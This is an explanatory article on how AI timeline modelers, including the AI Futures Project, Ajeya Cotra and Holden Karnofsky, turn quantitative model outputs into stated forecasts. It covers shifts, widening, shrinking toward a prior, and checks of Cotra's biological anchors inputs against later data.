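# How AI timeline modelers adjust their models' outputs by judgment

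## What lies between a model's output and a stated forecast

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability or have some effect on the world. Early timelines were often a single year. The history in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with Hans Moravec, who in 1988 forecast human-level AI for 2010 by comparing computers with the processing rate of the human brain. By 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. Since 2020 several researchers have built quantitative models that instead produce a probability distribution over dates, usually with a tail that extends for decades.

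The people who build or use these models often change the distribution a model produces and publish the changed version as their own view, which many of them call an "all-things-considered" forecast. The model output is the distribution before anyone alters it. The stated forecast is the distribution or median that a person gives as their own view. An adjustment is any change a person makes by judgment to get from the model output to the stated forecast. Some adjustments account for a specific omission, such as a possible shortage of training data. Others reflect a general suspicion that the model is wrong somewhere.

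### How a timeline model works

Most of these models use a quantity called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. Algorithmic efficiency rises each year as developers find algorithms that need fewer operations for the same result. If a company trains with four times last year's compute, and its algorithms now need only a third of the compute for the same result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

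Measuring how much compute a better algorithm saves requires a way to tell when two systems are equally capable, so effective compute always depends on a capability metric. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, acknowledges this in its August 2026 notes and adds that treating training compute as one number that determines capability looks increasingly doubtful.

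A modeler next estimates how much effective compute the milestone requires. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report based this estimate on the human brain, as did Tom Davidson's takeoff model and GATE, a model from the research organisation Epoch. The AI Futures Model instead extrapolates a benchmark trend from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, in the length of coding tasks (in human working time) that AI systems can complete. The modelers guess what length would amount to full automation of coding.

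The next step is to calculate how long growth in effective compute will take to reach the requirement. In an invented example, the requirement is a million times the effective compute of today's systems, and effective compute grows twelvefold a year, so the milestone arrives in about five and a half years. If the gap is a factor of only ten thousand, it arrives in under four years, and if the gap is a factor of a billion, in more than eight. A modeler who is unsure of the gap puts a probability distribution on it, and another on each remaining uncertain quantity. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value from each distribution, calculates the arrival date, and repeats this many times. The share of runs that reach the milestone by January 2030 is the model's probability for that date.

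Real models let the growth rate change over time. Limits on chips, investment and energy may slow growth, while AI that helps with AI research may speed it up, and the faster progress then produces AI that helps more.

A much smaller model, with three inputs, illustrates the procedure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the engineers at such companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, estimated that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20. Uplift minus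 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

### Where judgment enters

Surveys of employees at the AI company Anthropic implied that uplift was doubling roughly every three and a half months, after the modelers corrected for one unusually strong system. Kokotajlo used five months instead because he was partly deferring to Eli Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both had the sense that uplift was doubling more slowly. With a doubling time of three and a half months, the Automated Coder arrives in November 2027, six months earlier than with Kokotajlo's figure. He made this adjustment to an input, before the model had produced any output.

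Timeline models contain many judgments about parameters. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of the values in its model and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

Modelers also use judgment to choose between models or weight them. In August 2026 the three authors had three ways to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires: METR's time horizons, coding uplift, and the revenue of the leading AI company. Each author gave each method a weight, and the software used those weights to combine the results. Modelers choose the shape of a curve by judgment too. Kokotajlo preferred a time-horizon trend whose doublings get faster, and reported in December 2025 that a plain exponential, with his other parameters held fixed, would put the Automated Coder five years later.

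Strictly speaking, only a change to a model's finished distribution counts as an adjustment. Brendan Halstead made a clear one in August 2026. With his parameters and weights, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%, according to AI Futures Project.

The distinction between a model's output and a judgmental adjustment is easy to state but hard to maintain, because modelers can move a consideration from one to the other. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project extrapolated AI revenue outside its model and gave the result some weight in its authors' stated forecasts. By August 2026, revenue was one of the three methods inside the model, so a consideration that had been part of the same people's adjustment became part of their model's output.

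Modelers can also make judgmental adjustments through a model's inputs. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the authors entered a median current growth rate of five to seven times a year, partly to allow for influences on revenue that their equations leave out. Another modeler might have entered ten and then lengthened the resulting timelines by hand. The two forecasts would be much the same, but only the second would appear to have been adjusted.

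A modeler can also watch the output while choosing the inputs, and stop when it looks right. The three authors say they did their best not to look at results while setting parameters, and they disclose one exception: Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift values. Because judgment can enter through the inputs, the size of an adjustment is a poor guide to how much judgment a forecast contains. A small adjustment may mean that the modeler trusts the model, or that the modeler had already built the same doubts into it.

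Forecasters who share a model can therefore still state different forecasts. In August 2026, the three authors' stated medians for an Automated Coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Differences in parameters, weights and adjustments all contribute to the 26-month gap between the earliest and latest.

### When the question changes

Two forecasts can differ without any adjustment by judgment because they predict different things, usually different milestones. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations, a 69-year difference due to wording. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several things that people call timelines, including the time until a system has particular capabilities, the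 time until it has some impact on the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer alter the course of events. A model's date for the first can differ from a personal forecast of the last without contradicting it.

A forecast's conditions matter as much as its milestone and are easier to overlook. A forecast may concern what will happen, or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. The AI Futures Project left this vague for some time. Its supplementary materials implied that the authors allowed for non-technical slowdowns such as government intervention, while some of the authors explicitly assumed there would be none. Since August 2026 they have forecast when milestones would arrive if progress went as fast as is technically feasible. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) likewise assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

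AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* gives a sense of how much such a condition could matter. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction, so the ten years are only an illustration. But someone who took a model output with a median of 2030, expected governments to intervene, and stated 2040 could do so without doubting the model at all, because they would be forecasting the date with intervention rather than without it.

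### Kinds of adjustment

A shift moves the median earlier or later. Widening moves probability into the early tail, the late tail or both, and leaves the median roughly where it was. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 was adjusted in both ways, as one author shifted its output and another widened it. These two terms describe how the distribution changed, while the other terms describe why.

An unmodeled bottleneck is a factor missing from the model that could delay arrival. Training data is the standard example, since a model may project growth in compute and improvements in algorithms without accounting for whether there will be enough data. A modeler who adjusts for a bottleneck shifts the median later, or adds probability to the late tail if the bottleneck may never slow progress.

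A modeler who adjusts a forecast for an obstacle may count it twice if the model's data already reflect it. Halstead worried that AI systems' unreliable judgment and imperfect alignment with their users' aims might hold back coding automation. But he also noticed that these defects had already been reducing coding uplift, so a trend fitted to past uplift included their effect. A further discount makes sense only if the defects will hold back automation more in future than they have so far. The critic Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with a clear pass or fail, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in messy real work. If he is right, a forecast from a benchmark-based model should be moved later. A model built on uplift at real companies needs less correction for this, though self-reported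 uplift has its own bias.

Omissions can also make modeled progress too slow. Several of these models leave out the automation of chip design and production, which would speed up progress once AI is already very capable.

A forecaster can read a model's output as an upper or lower bound. Suppose a model assumes that developers will find no shortcut to a milestone, and gives a 40% chance of reaching it by 2040. Someone who expects shortcuts may read this as "at least 40%". This commits them to less than a shift would, because it gives the direction of the adjustment but not its size. To state their own forecast, they still have to decide how far above 40% to go, and they can't get that from the model.

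Deference means moving toward what other forecasters think. A modeler can defer on the output, for example by averaging it with a colleague's median, or on a parameter, as with Kokotajlo's five months. Either way, deference tends to bring forecasts closer together and makes their agreement less informative. Once Kokotajlo has borrowed from Lifland, a match between their dates is weaker evidence than a match between two forecasters who had never spoken.

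### Shrinking toward a prior

The remaining kind of adjustment has a formula. To shrink toward a prior is to average the model output with a distribution held on other grounds:

P(stated) = w · P(model) + (1 − w) · P(prior)

Each P is the probability that the milestone arrives by a fixed date, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the forecaster trusts the model.

The reasoning comes from a paper about catastrophes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. The report gives only the chance of disaster *if its argument is sound*. Write X for the disaster and A for the soundness of the argument. Then

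P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster given a flaw, the overall probability of disaster is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. More careful work on the report could not have fixed this, because an argument can allow for errors in some of its parts, but it takes a separate argument to allow for the chance that the whole argument fails.

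For timelines, P(A) corresponds to w, and the chance given a flawed argument corresponds to the prior. Ord and colleagues say their correction usually matters only for extreme probabilities, and that it might turn 10% into 10.001%. That holds when flaws are rare, but they are surely more common in timeline models. The paper sorts possible flaws into theory, model and calculation. In a timeline model, ability may not track effective compute (theory), the curve may have the wrong shape (model), and the code may contain a bug (calculation). The paper cites audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use. If the chance of a serious flaw is 25% instead of 0.1%, the correction is large even for a probability near 50%.

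The formula fits imperfectly because it treats a model as either sound or worthless, and a model whose dates are a year too late is neither. It also requires a prior that is independent of the model. If a modeler's background view already rests on the same benchmark trends as the model, the formula averages two estimates based on the same evidence.

A reader also can't recover the weight on the model, w, and the prior from a published forecast. Halstead cut 70% to 60% for 2030 and about 90% to 80% for 2035. The formula gives those results with w = 0.8 and priors of 20% and 40%, but also with w = 0.5 and priors of 50% and 70%. Someone using the first set of values trusts the model more but has a more sceptical prior. Halstead gave his reasons and the size of the cut, and he may not have had a formula in mind.

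The value of w should respond to evidence, such as that in the November 2026 update. METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and Lifland and colleagues took this to imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based distributions had put the probability of an acceleration that large by that month at under 4%. If someone started with w = 0.75 and thought such a surprise had a 20% chance if the model was flawed and a 4% chance if it was sound, Bayes' rule would lower their w to about 0.38.

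A full cut of that size would require taking the estimate at face value, and there are two reasons not to. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data behind the estimate, so outsiders cannot check it.

Shrinking toward a prior can look like a shift or like widening. If the prior has the same median as the model output but a broader spread, the median stays the same and both tails grow. If the prior is later, the median moves later, though often by less than people expect. Suppose a model gives 50% by 2030 and 60% by 2032, and a prior gives 20% by 2032. With a weight of w = 0.75 on the model, the mixture reaches 50% in 2032, so the median moves two years later whether the prior's own median is 2050 or 2150.

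### Two modelers and one prior

Shrinking toward a prior reduces the influence of each forecaster's own model, but whether it brings their forecasts closer together depends on how much each of them shrinks.

Suppose modeler A's model gives a 60% probability by some date, modeler B's gives 40%, and both modelers hold a prior of 20%. If both put a weight of w = 0.75 on their model's output and the rest on the prior, A states 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50%, and B states 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 20 = 35%. The spread between them falls from 20 points to 15. If A instead trusts the model more, with w = 0.9, and B trusts it less, with w = 0.5, A states 56% and B states 30%. The spread then grows from 20 points to 26, although both modelers moved toward the same prior.

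| A's trust | B's trust | A's prior | B's prior | A states | B states | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 20% | 20% | 50% | 35% | 15 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 56% | 30% | 26 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 20% | 20% | 40% | 38% | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 40% | 10% | 55% | 32.5% | 22.5 |

With a shared prior and equal trust, the new spread is w times the old one, so it shrinks whenever w is below 1. Unequal trust can widen the spread, but it can also narrow it. In the third row, trust is just as unequal as in the second, but A, whose output is further from the prior, is the one with less trust in their output, and the disagreement almost disappears. When both outputs are on the same side of the prior, the spread grows only if the person with the more extreme output also trusts it sufficiently more.

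In the last row, the two people have different priors. If both give their models the same weight, the gap between their adjusted forecasts is a weighted average of the gap between their models' outputs (20 points) and the gap between their priors (30 points). Adjusting therefore widens the gap between people whose priors differ more than their models' outputs do.

If two modelers both add two years to their medians for unknown errors, the gap between the medians stays the same. The gap widens if the modeler with the later median adds two years for a data shortage while the other treats their model's output as the latest plausible date and moves their median earlier.

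## Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report and her own forecast

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, asked one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive. She answered with a 169-page report and a spreadsheet that anyone could alter. TAI is AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Cotra defined it more precisely as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

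Her model's median was about 2050, and so was her own. By August 2022 her own median was 2040.

### How the model produces a date

The report treats compute as a key bottleneck, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, so it forecasts when transformative AI will arrive by estimating when someone can afford enough compute to train it. Scott Alexander's explainer *Biological Anchors*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2022, goes through the steps.

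Cotra started from an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second. She assumed a machine would need ten times as many, and used trends from past machine-learning projects to estimate how much compute would be needed to train a neural network of that size. That estimate depends heavily on the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how long a system must act before anyone can tell how well it did. A system that predicts the next word gets feedback in about a second, while one that runs a company might wait years. Cotra considered short, medium and long horizons, each needing a thousand times more compute than the one before.

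She added three anchors taken more directly from biology. One is the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. Another is all the computation animal nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. The last treats the human genome as if it were the adjustable numbers in a neural network. She then weighted all six anchors by how plausible she found them.

| Anchor | Training compute at 2020 efficiency (FLOP) | Weight |
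|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10³³ | 30% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights on the anchors add up to 90%. Cotra left the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor badly underestimates the requirement. Her model therefore already includes a little shrinking. In the shrinking formula, it has a weight of 0.9 on the anchors and 0.1 on a prior in which TAI is very far off.

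The second half of the model projects when a developer will be able to afford the training run for TAI. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and she assumed the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, with spending doubling every two years after that until it reached about 1% of GDP. A training run that required 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars at 2020 prices. If algorithms also halve the requirement every two and a half years, ten years of progress cuts that cost by a factor of 256, to about $40 trillion.

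For any year, the model's output is the share of the requirement distribution that the largest budget can cover. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, writes that this share can "roughly" be read as the probability of TAI by that year. That reading requires a small judgment, since a company that can afford a training run still has to carry it out.

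### The output and Cotra's own view

In Part 4 of the report, Cotra gave her best guess, along with the most conservative and most aggressive results she found plausible. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* (2022) collects the figures and quotes her remarks on them.

| Inputs | TAI by 2036 | TAI by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Best guess | 18% | 80% | about 2050 |
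| Aggressive | 45% | 90% | about 2040 |

The 2050 figure is rounded from 2053 in the spreadsheet. The outer rows are forecasts that Cotra could imagine coming to hold, not the ends of a confidence interval. She wrote that any probability from 2% to 45% by 2036 "could potentially be defensible". With the same equations, her judgment about inputs could place the median anywhere in a fifty-year range. When she posted the *Draft report on AI timelines* in September 2020, she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the graphs without context.

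Cotra acknowledged that her model left things out. It assumes that someone trains a single enormous system, but she thought TAI would more likely come from many systems working together, much as the Industrial Revolution came from many technologies. For that reason, the model's date is an upper bound. She had other reasons to treat it as a lower bound and, according to Astral Codex Ten, compromised by treating it as a central estimate. She also did not model outside events that might halt AI research.

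Cotra's net adjustment to the model's results was close to zero. In 2022, she said the results had roughly matched her all-things-considered probabilities, because other ways of thinking about timelines had not given her much reason to move away from them. She also said that her numbers fluctuated, and that she would have given meaningfully different ones on a different day. Her 2022 calculations use 15% as her earlier probability for 2036, while the report has 18%, a difference well within that day-to-day variation.

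Two omissions that cancel at the median can still widen the tails. If one might bring TAI forward by ten years and another might delay it by ten, a forecaster unsure of both should keep the median and widen the distribution. Cotra's reasoning therefore supports keeping her median, but gives less support for keeping the tails as they are.

### The 2022 update

In August 2022, Cotra put the probability of transformative AI (TAI) at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. She calculated that, to raise her probability for 2036 from 15% in 2020 to 35%, what she had seen and thought since then must have been about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Her new median, 2040, was also the date she had called the most aggressive plausible median in 2020.

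She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance but did not say how many of the ten years each accounted for. The first was that she had changed the milestone. In 2020 it was a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most of machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon build an AI scientist. If human researchers would need ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, and AI developers make the field ten times faster, that work would take one year.

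That change affected the model's inputs. A system that automates one field can be smaller than one that automates them all. It may also not need to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, a requirement that had raised Cotra's estimate of the horizon length to several hours. She no longer thought the first transformative systems would need this ability, but she stressed that she had seen little evidence that training it would take less compute than she had thought.

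Other reasons changed the model's inputs but not the milestone. The short-horizon anchor had assumed an average horizon of about 32 seconds, against one second for a language model like GPT-3, so she gave separate weight to the possibility that a scaled-up language model would be enough. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, which made her slightly more confident in an assumption she had given an 80% probability. She had also got the 2020 price of compute wrong by a factor of nearly ten, but a factor of ten equals only about two and a half years of growth at the report's later rates for algorithms, hardware and spending combined.

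Two of Cotra's reasons for shortening her timelines came from outside the existing model. She expected progress to exceed the trendlines because profitable AI would attract more investment in research and AI would automate some of that research. Her spreadsheet had no way to represent either effect. She had also seen AI beat forecasters' expectations on several benchmarks. The model makes no predictions about benchmarks, so she counted this as "some update" toward shorter timelines and said she was unsure how large it should be.

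A few considerations pointed to a later date. Cotra was surprised that companies had not commercialised language models more vigorously, which is evidence from outside her model. DeepMind researchers had also found that large models should train on more data than developers had been using. Cotra's method fixes the size of the AI model by analogy with the brain and then estimates how much data it needs, so the finding raised her compute requirement, an input to her forecast. Several readers were baffled that a more efficient way to train AI could lengthen anyone's timeline. If she had instead fixed the level of performance that TAI requires, the finding would have shortened her timeline.

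She also described pressures on her judgment that she did not know how to correct for. A large revision would make her earlier work look less reasonable, which gave her an incentive to revise too little. But most of her social circle believed in short timelines, and for two years people had constantly told her that hers were too long and hardly ever that they were too short. She guessed that her revision might have brought her near the median of the people she spent most time with. The spread between modelers' forecasts shrank, but social influence may explain some of that. One reader observed that people in these debates gave very different arguments but quite similar median years.

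The new forecast also shows what can go wrong when someone sets percentiles by hand. Cotra mentioned in passing that she had arrived at a 10% probability by about 2026. Combined with her other figures, that gives the following:

| Period | Probability added | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 to 2026 | 10 points | about 2.5 |
| 2026 to 2030 | 5 points | 1.25 |
| 2030 to 2036 | 20 points | 3.3 |
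| 2036 to 2040 | 15 points | 3.75 |
| 2040 to 2050 | 10 points | 1 |

Readers noticed that the probability Cotra's forecast assigned to each year dipped in the late 2020s and fell sharply at 2040. She broadly defended the drop at 2040, arguing that spending on AI can't keep growing at boom rates for decades, so each later year adds less probability. She offered no similar defence of the dip, which a model with smooth growth curves would not have produced, and she conceded that 10% by 2026 looked a bit high.

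Cotra has since moved her forecast earlier again, though for a milestone weaker than TAI. Her 2025 forecast amounted to about 25% by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032. The 2020 model gives TAI about 5% by 2028 and 9% to 11% by 2031 or 2032, so her probabilities were by then roughly five times the model's. The easier milestone accounts for part of the difference, though one forecaster who made the comparison thought the harder one would add only about two years to the median.

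### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety, attacked the report in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue that begins with Moravec's failed 1988 forecast. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy differently. They presumably use computation differently too, and not knowing how doesn't make the comparison any better.

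If the anchors carry so little information, something else must determine the date. Yudkowsky invokes Platt's law, a half-serious rule that any forecast will put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra wrote in 2020 and her model gave 2052, close to thirty years later. Astral Codex Ten suggests that forecasters may be fudging the numbers until they reach a familiar sort of answer, in which case the model only justifies an intuition they already had.

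The evidence for the law is weak. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to a collection of past forecasts and found a poor match. The match improved when he dropped every forecast later than 2100, a cutoff he admitted was arbitrary, and the median of the remaining forecasts was 25 years out. But the suspicion about Cotra's inputs could still be justified even if the law is wrong.

Yudkowsky's imagined Open Philanthropy replies that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have pointed to about 2050. If the model only expressed a habit of placing AI thirty years away, it should have given 2030 when run as of 2000. But running the model from an earlier starting point still uses the weights picked in 2020, so the exercise shows that the arithmetic is stable but gives no evidence about how the weights were chosen. Open Philanthropy's Karnofsky published a reply to Yudkowsky in December 2021,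 and according to Astral Codex Ten, much of the exchange was about whether the report carried enough caveats. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky had already told sceptics in general that he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, and that he valued the method as a way to set limits on the date.

Cotra's model and her own forecast both gave 2050. If she had formed her view separately, and it was equally likely to fall anywhere in her plausible range of 2040 to 2090, it would have come within five years of the model's median about one time in five. If she chose the weights with her own view in mind, or took her view from the model, a match is close to certain. The match therefore favours dependence over independence by about five to one. Her own account, in which nothing else pushed her away from the model's results, suggests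 that the model did much to shape her view. That is a respectable way to form a forecast, but it means the two figures amount to one estimate, and their agreement is not evidence that either is right.

In his Astral Codex Ten explainer, Alexander changed the spreadsheet's anchor weights and its assumptions about spending, economic growth, hardware and algorithms, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This small shift is weak evidence that the result would be hard to fudge, because his changes partly offset each other. For instance, he made algorithms improve faster and hardware more slowly. Cotra's own scenarios, whose inputs all lean the same way, better show how far she could have moved the median through her choice of inputs.

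Yudkowsky also thought the report's dates were too late, mainly because he expected someone to find a better paradigm before deep learning succeeded. His imagined opponents reply that a new paradigm might need more compute, and that Moravec's mistake was to expect AI too soon. Forecasters have since moved to much earlier dates, though no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind has appeared.

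### Which inputs were wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) checks the report's projections against five years of data. It draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch's measurements. The review concerns Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which builds on Cotra's, but most of it applies to both models.

Cotra forecast the price of compute and companies' willingness to spend well, at a time when a billion-dollar training run seemed far-fetched. But she underestimated algorithmic progress, forecasting that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch measured 200%, a tripling. She forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth, measured on a log scale.

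Cotra had said in the report that this was the component she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system that nobody has trained. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment in whether and how much to shade upward".

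A 16-month halving time is an improvement of about 68% a year. Her argument for lowering that figure was sensible, and she labelled the adjustment as judgment, but the figure was already too low. The adjustment accounts for roughly 30% of the error in this input, and the rest came from the source. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task, and the source's task, matching a 2012 image classifier, was an easy one.

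When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030. As Astral Codex Ten remarks, this matches what people now expect, but those expectations are also forecasts. Only the growth rates have been checked against measurements.

Cotra could have got the same median by adjusting the output instead, but the rest of the distribution would have been different. The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP. If training compute grew at a constant rate from there, it would reach three of her anchors after the following times.

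| Requirement (FLOP) | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 12.6 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| 10³³ | 18.0 | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| 10³⁶ | 23.4 | 12.6 | 10.7 |

(The report's dates are later than these because its spending growth slows after 2025.) A faster growth rate takes more years off a distant date than off a near one. A flat shift of eight years would be about right for the middle row, too large for the first and too small for the last. Correcting the input also narrows the range of dates from nearly eleven years to about six, while a flat shift would leave the range unchanged.

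Cotra's 2022 revision moved her median in the direction that later data supported, though her reasons did not include having misjudged the past rate of algorithmic progress. This is the best argument for adjusting a model's output, because other evidence can show that a forecast is too late before anyone knows which part of the model is wrong. The benchmark results may have been surprising because the estimate of past algorithmic progress was wrong, but there may equally have been another cause, since one reader pointed out that the biggest surprises came from fairly simple techniques combined with massive compute.

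Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed the model's inputs instead that same year. His *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* keeps Cotra's framework but replaces the assumptions he thought inaccurate, including the rate of algorithmic progress. His version gave a median of 2036, while Cotra, with much the same two years of new evidence, gave 2040. That difference is small for such uncertain forecasts, and one comparison can't show that correcting inputs works better in general. But readers can check Hobbhahn's rate of algorithmic progress against Epoch's measurements, and they have no similar way to check how many years a surprising benchmark result should move a forecast.

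A commenter on the *Draft report on AI timelines* had recommended a similar approach. The commenter thought too many people ran Cotra's model and some other method, then averaged the two dates. The commenter suggested that they instead put their disagreements into the model, extend it where it lacked something important, and adjust the result by hand only for whatever remained.

That advice helps only if the modeler knows which input to doubt. In 2020 Cotra doubted her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress and told her readers so, but the model used a single value for it, so her doubt had no effect on the output. The output gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as forecasters' current medians. Hobbhahn also argued that quantities such as algorithmic efficiency should have been distributions. If Cotra had entered a range from 30% to 200% a year, the model would have given much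 more probability to early dates, even before she adjusted its output.

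## Reading a model as a bound: Holden Karnofsky and Epoch's Direct Approach

In a 2021 essay, Holden Karnofsky argued that Cotra's biological anchors model is about "bounding, not pinpointing" timelines, so he could use it without believing its median. On this view, the model helps a forecaster see which probabilities would be hard to defend, and the forecaster settles the rest by informal judgment. In 2023, two researchers at Epoch built a method around an explicit upper bound on training compute, and Epoch then had to decide how to derive dates from the method.

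### Which way the model errs

Karnofsky contrasts Cotra's model with climate models. As he understands it, climate modelers make a best guess about each major factor that could raise or lower the temperature, then combine the guesses. Cotra's model leaves out factors that anyone can identify today and that will almost certainly matter, so the date it gives is not the most likely one, even if every input is right.

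Some of the missing factors would make TAI arrive sooner. Like Cotra, Karnofsky doubts that TAI will come from a single enormous training run. He expects companies to profit from narrow systems, reinvest the money, collect data on how people use them and gradually broaden them, until some combination of systems automates enough of science. His earlier summary of the report lists other ways to reduce the compute needed. Programmers might write parts of the system by hand, researchers might find methods that learn from fewer attempts, and the tasks that matter might be short enough that training on them takes little compute.

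Other factors missing from the model would delay it. In the model, affordable compute is enough, but a developer also needs researchers, experiments and a way to give an AI system a huge number of attempts at the task. Providing that many attempts may be prohibitively hard for something like scientific research. Some critics doubt that trial and error can ever teach a machine to reason as people do. Karnofsky would not bet on their being right, because he finds their record of predicting what AI will struggle with unimpressive and because a growing, well-funded field would have to miss the necessary breakthrough for decades.

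On balance, he thought the model's dates were more likely too late than too early, but he kept his own dates close to the report's because he preferred to be cautious.

### Karnofsky's own forecast

Karnofsky's *AI Timelines*, from September 2021, gives his overall forecast and the evidence he combined with the report.

| Source | TAI by 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, as he rounds it | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
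| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% |

Open Philanthropy's semi-informative priors method relies almost entirely on how long people have tried to build AI, how much labour and compute they have put in, and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. Karnofsky also considered economic history, including a projection of past growth that implies an explosion in output between 2043 and 2065. He considered a study of old AI forecasts too, which found that people often exaggerate how much hype there was. He gave no weights for any of this.

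Karnofsky explained how he reached a 50% chance of TAI by 2060. By then, according to the report, developers will be able to afford arguably the biggest training runs anyone could need, and researchers will have had forty years to remove other obstacles. He would be "at least mildly surprised" if TAI had not arrived. On most topics he equates mild surprise with a 60% to 65% chance, but he lowered the figure to 50% here because he thought there was a significant burden of proof.

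Karnofsky's discount is about what he would have got by taking a weighted average with the semi-informative prior. A weight of 0.75 on 62.5% and 0.25 on the prior's 13% gives 50%. The same weights on the report's 80% for 2100 and the prior's 20% give 65%, close to his two thirds. Karnofsky mentions no such formula, and two near-matches can't show that he used one, but they give an idea of the size of his discount.

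In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky says that he and Cotra both lean conservative for burden-of-proof reasons, he more than she. One reader replied that the burden reverses when deciding what to do, because people who prepare for early TAI will be in a better position even if it comes late, while people who wait may be unprepared. That seems to me a good reason to apply caution to the decision, where its direction is clearer, rather than to the probability.

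Karnofsky also gave ranges outside which he would struggle to understand someone else's forecast: a probability of 10% to 50% by 2036, 25% to 75% by 2060, and a third to 90% by 2100. These ranges are wide enough to include a median of 2036 at the top and a median after 2100 at the bottom.

### How the Direct Approach bounds training compute

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, complained that Cotra's compute requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and that models like hers yield no testable predictions about intermediate milestones. Their method, the Direct Approach, starts from language models rather than biology. These models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The method mainly assumes that if an expert cannot tell a system's work from a human's, the system must be at least as competent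 as the human.

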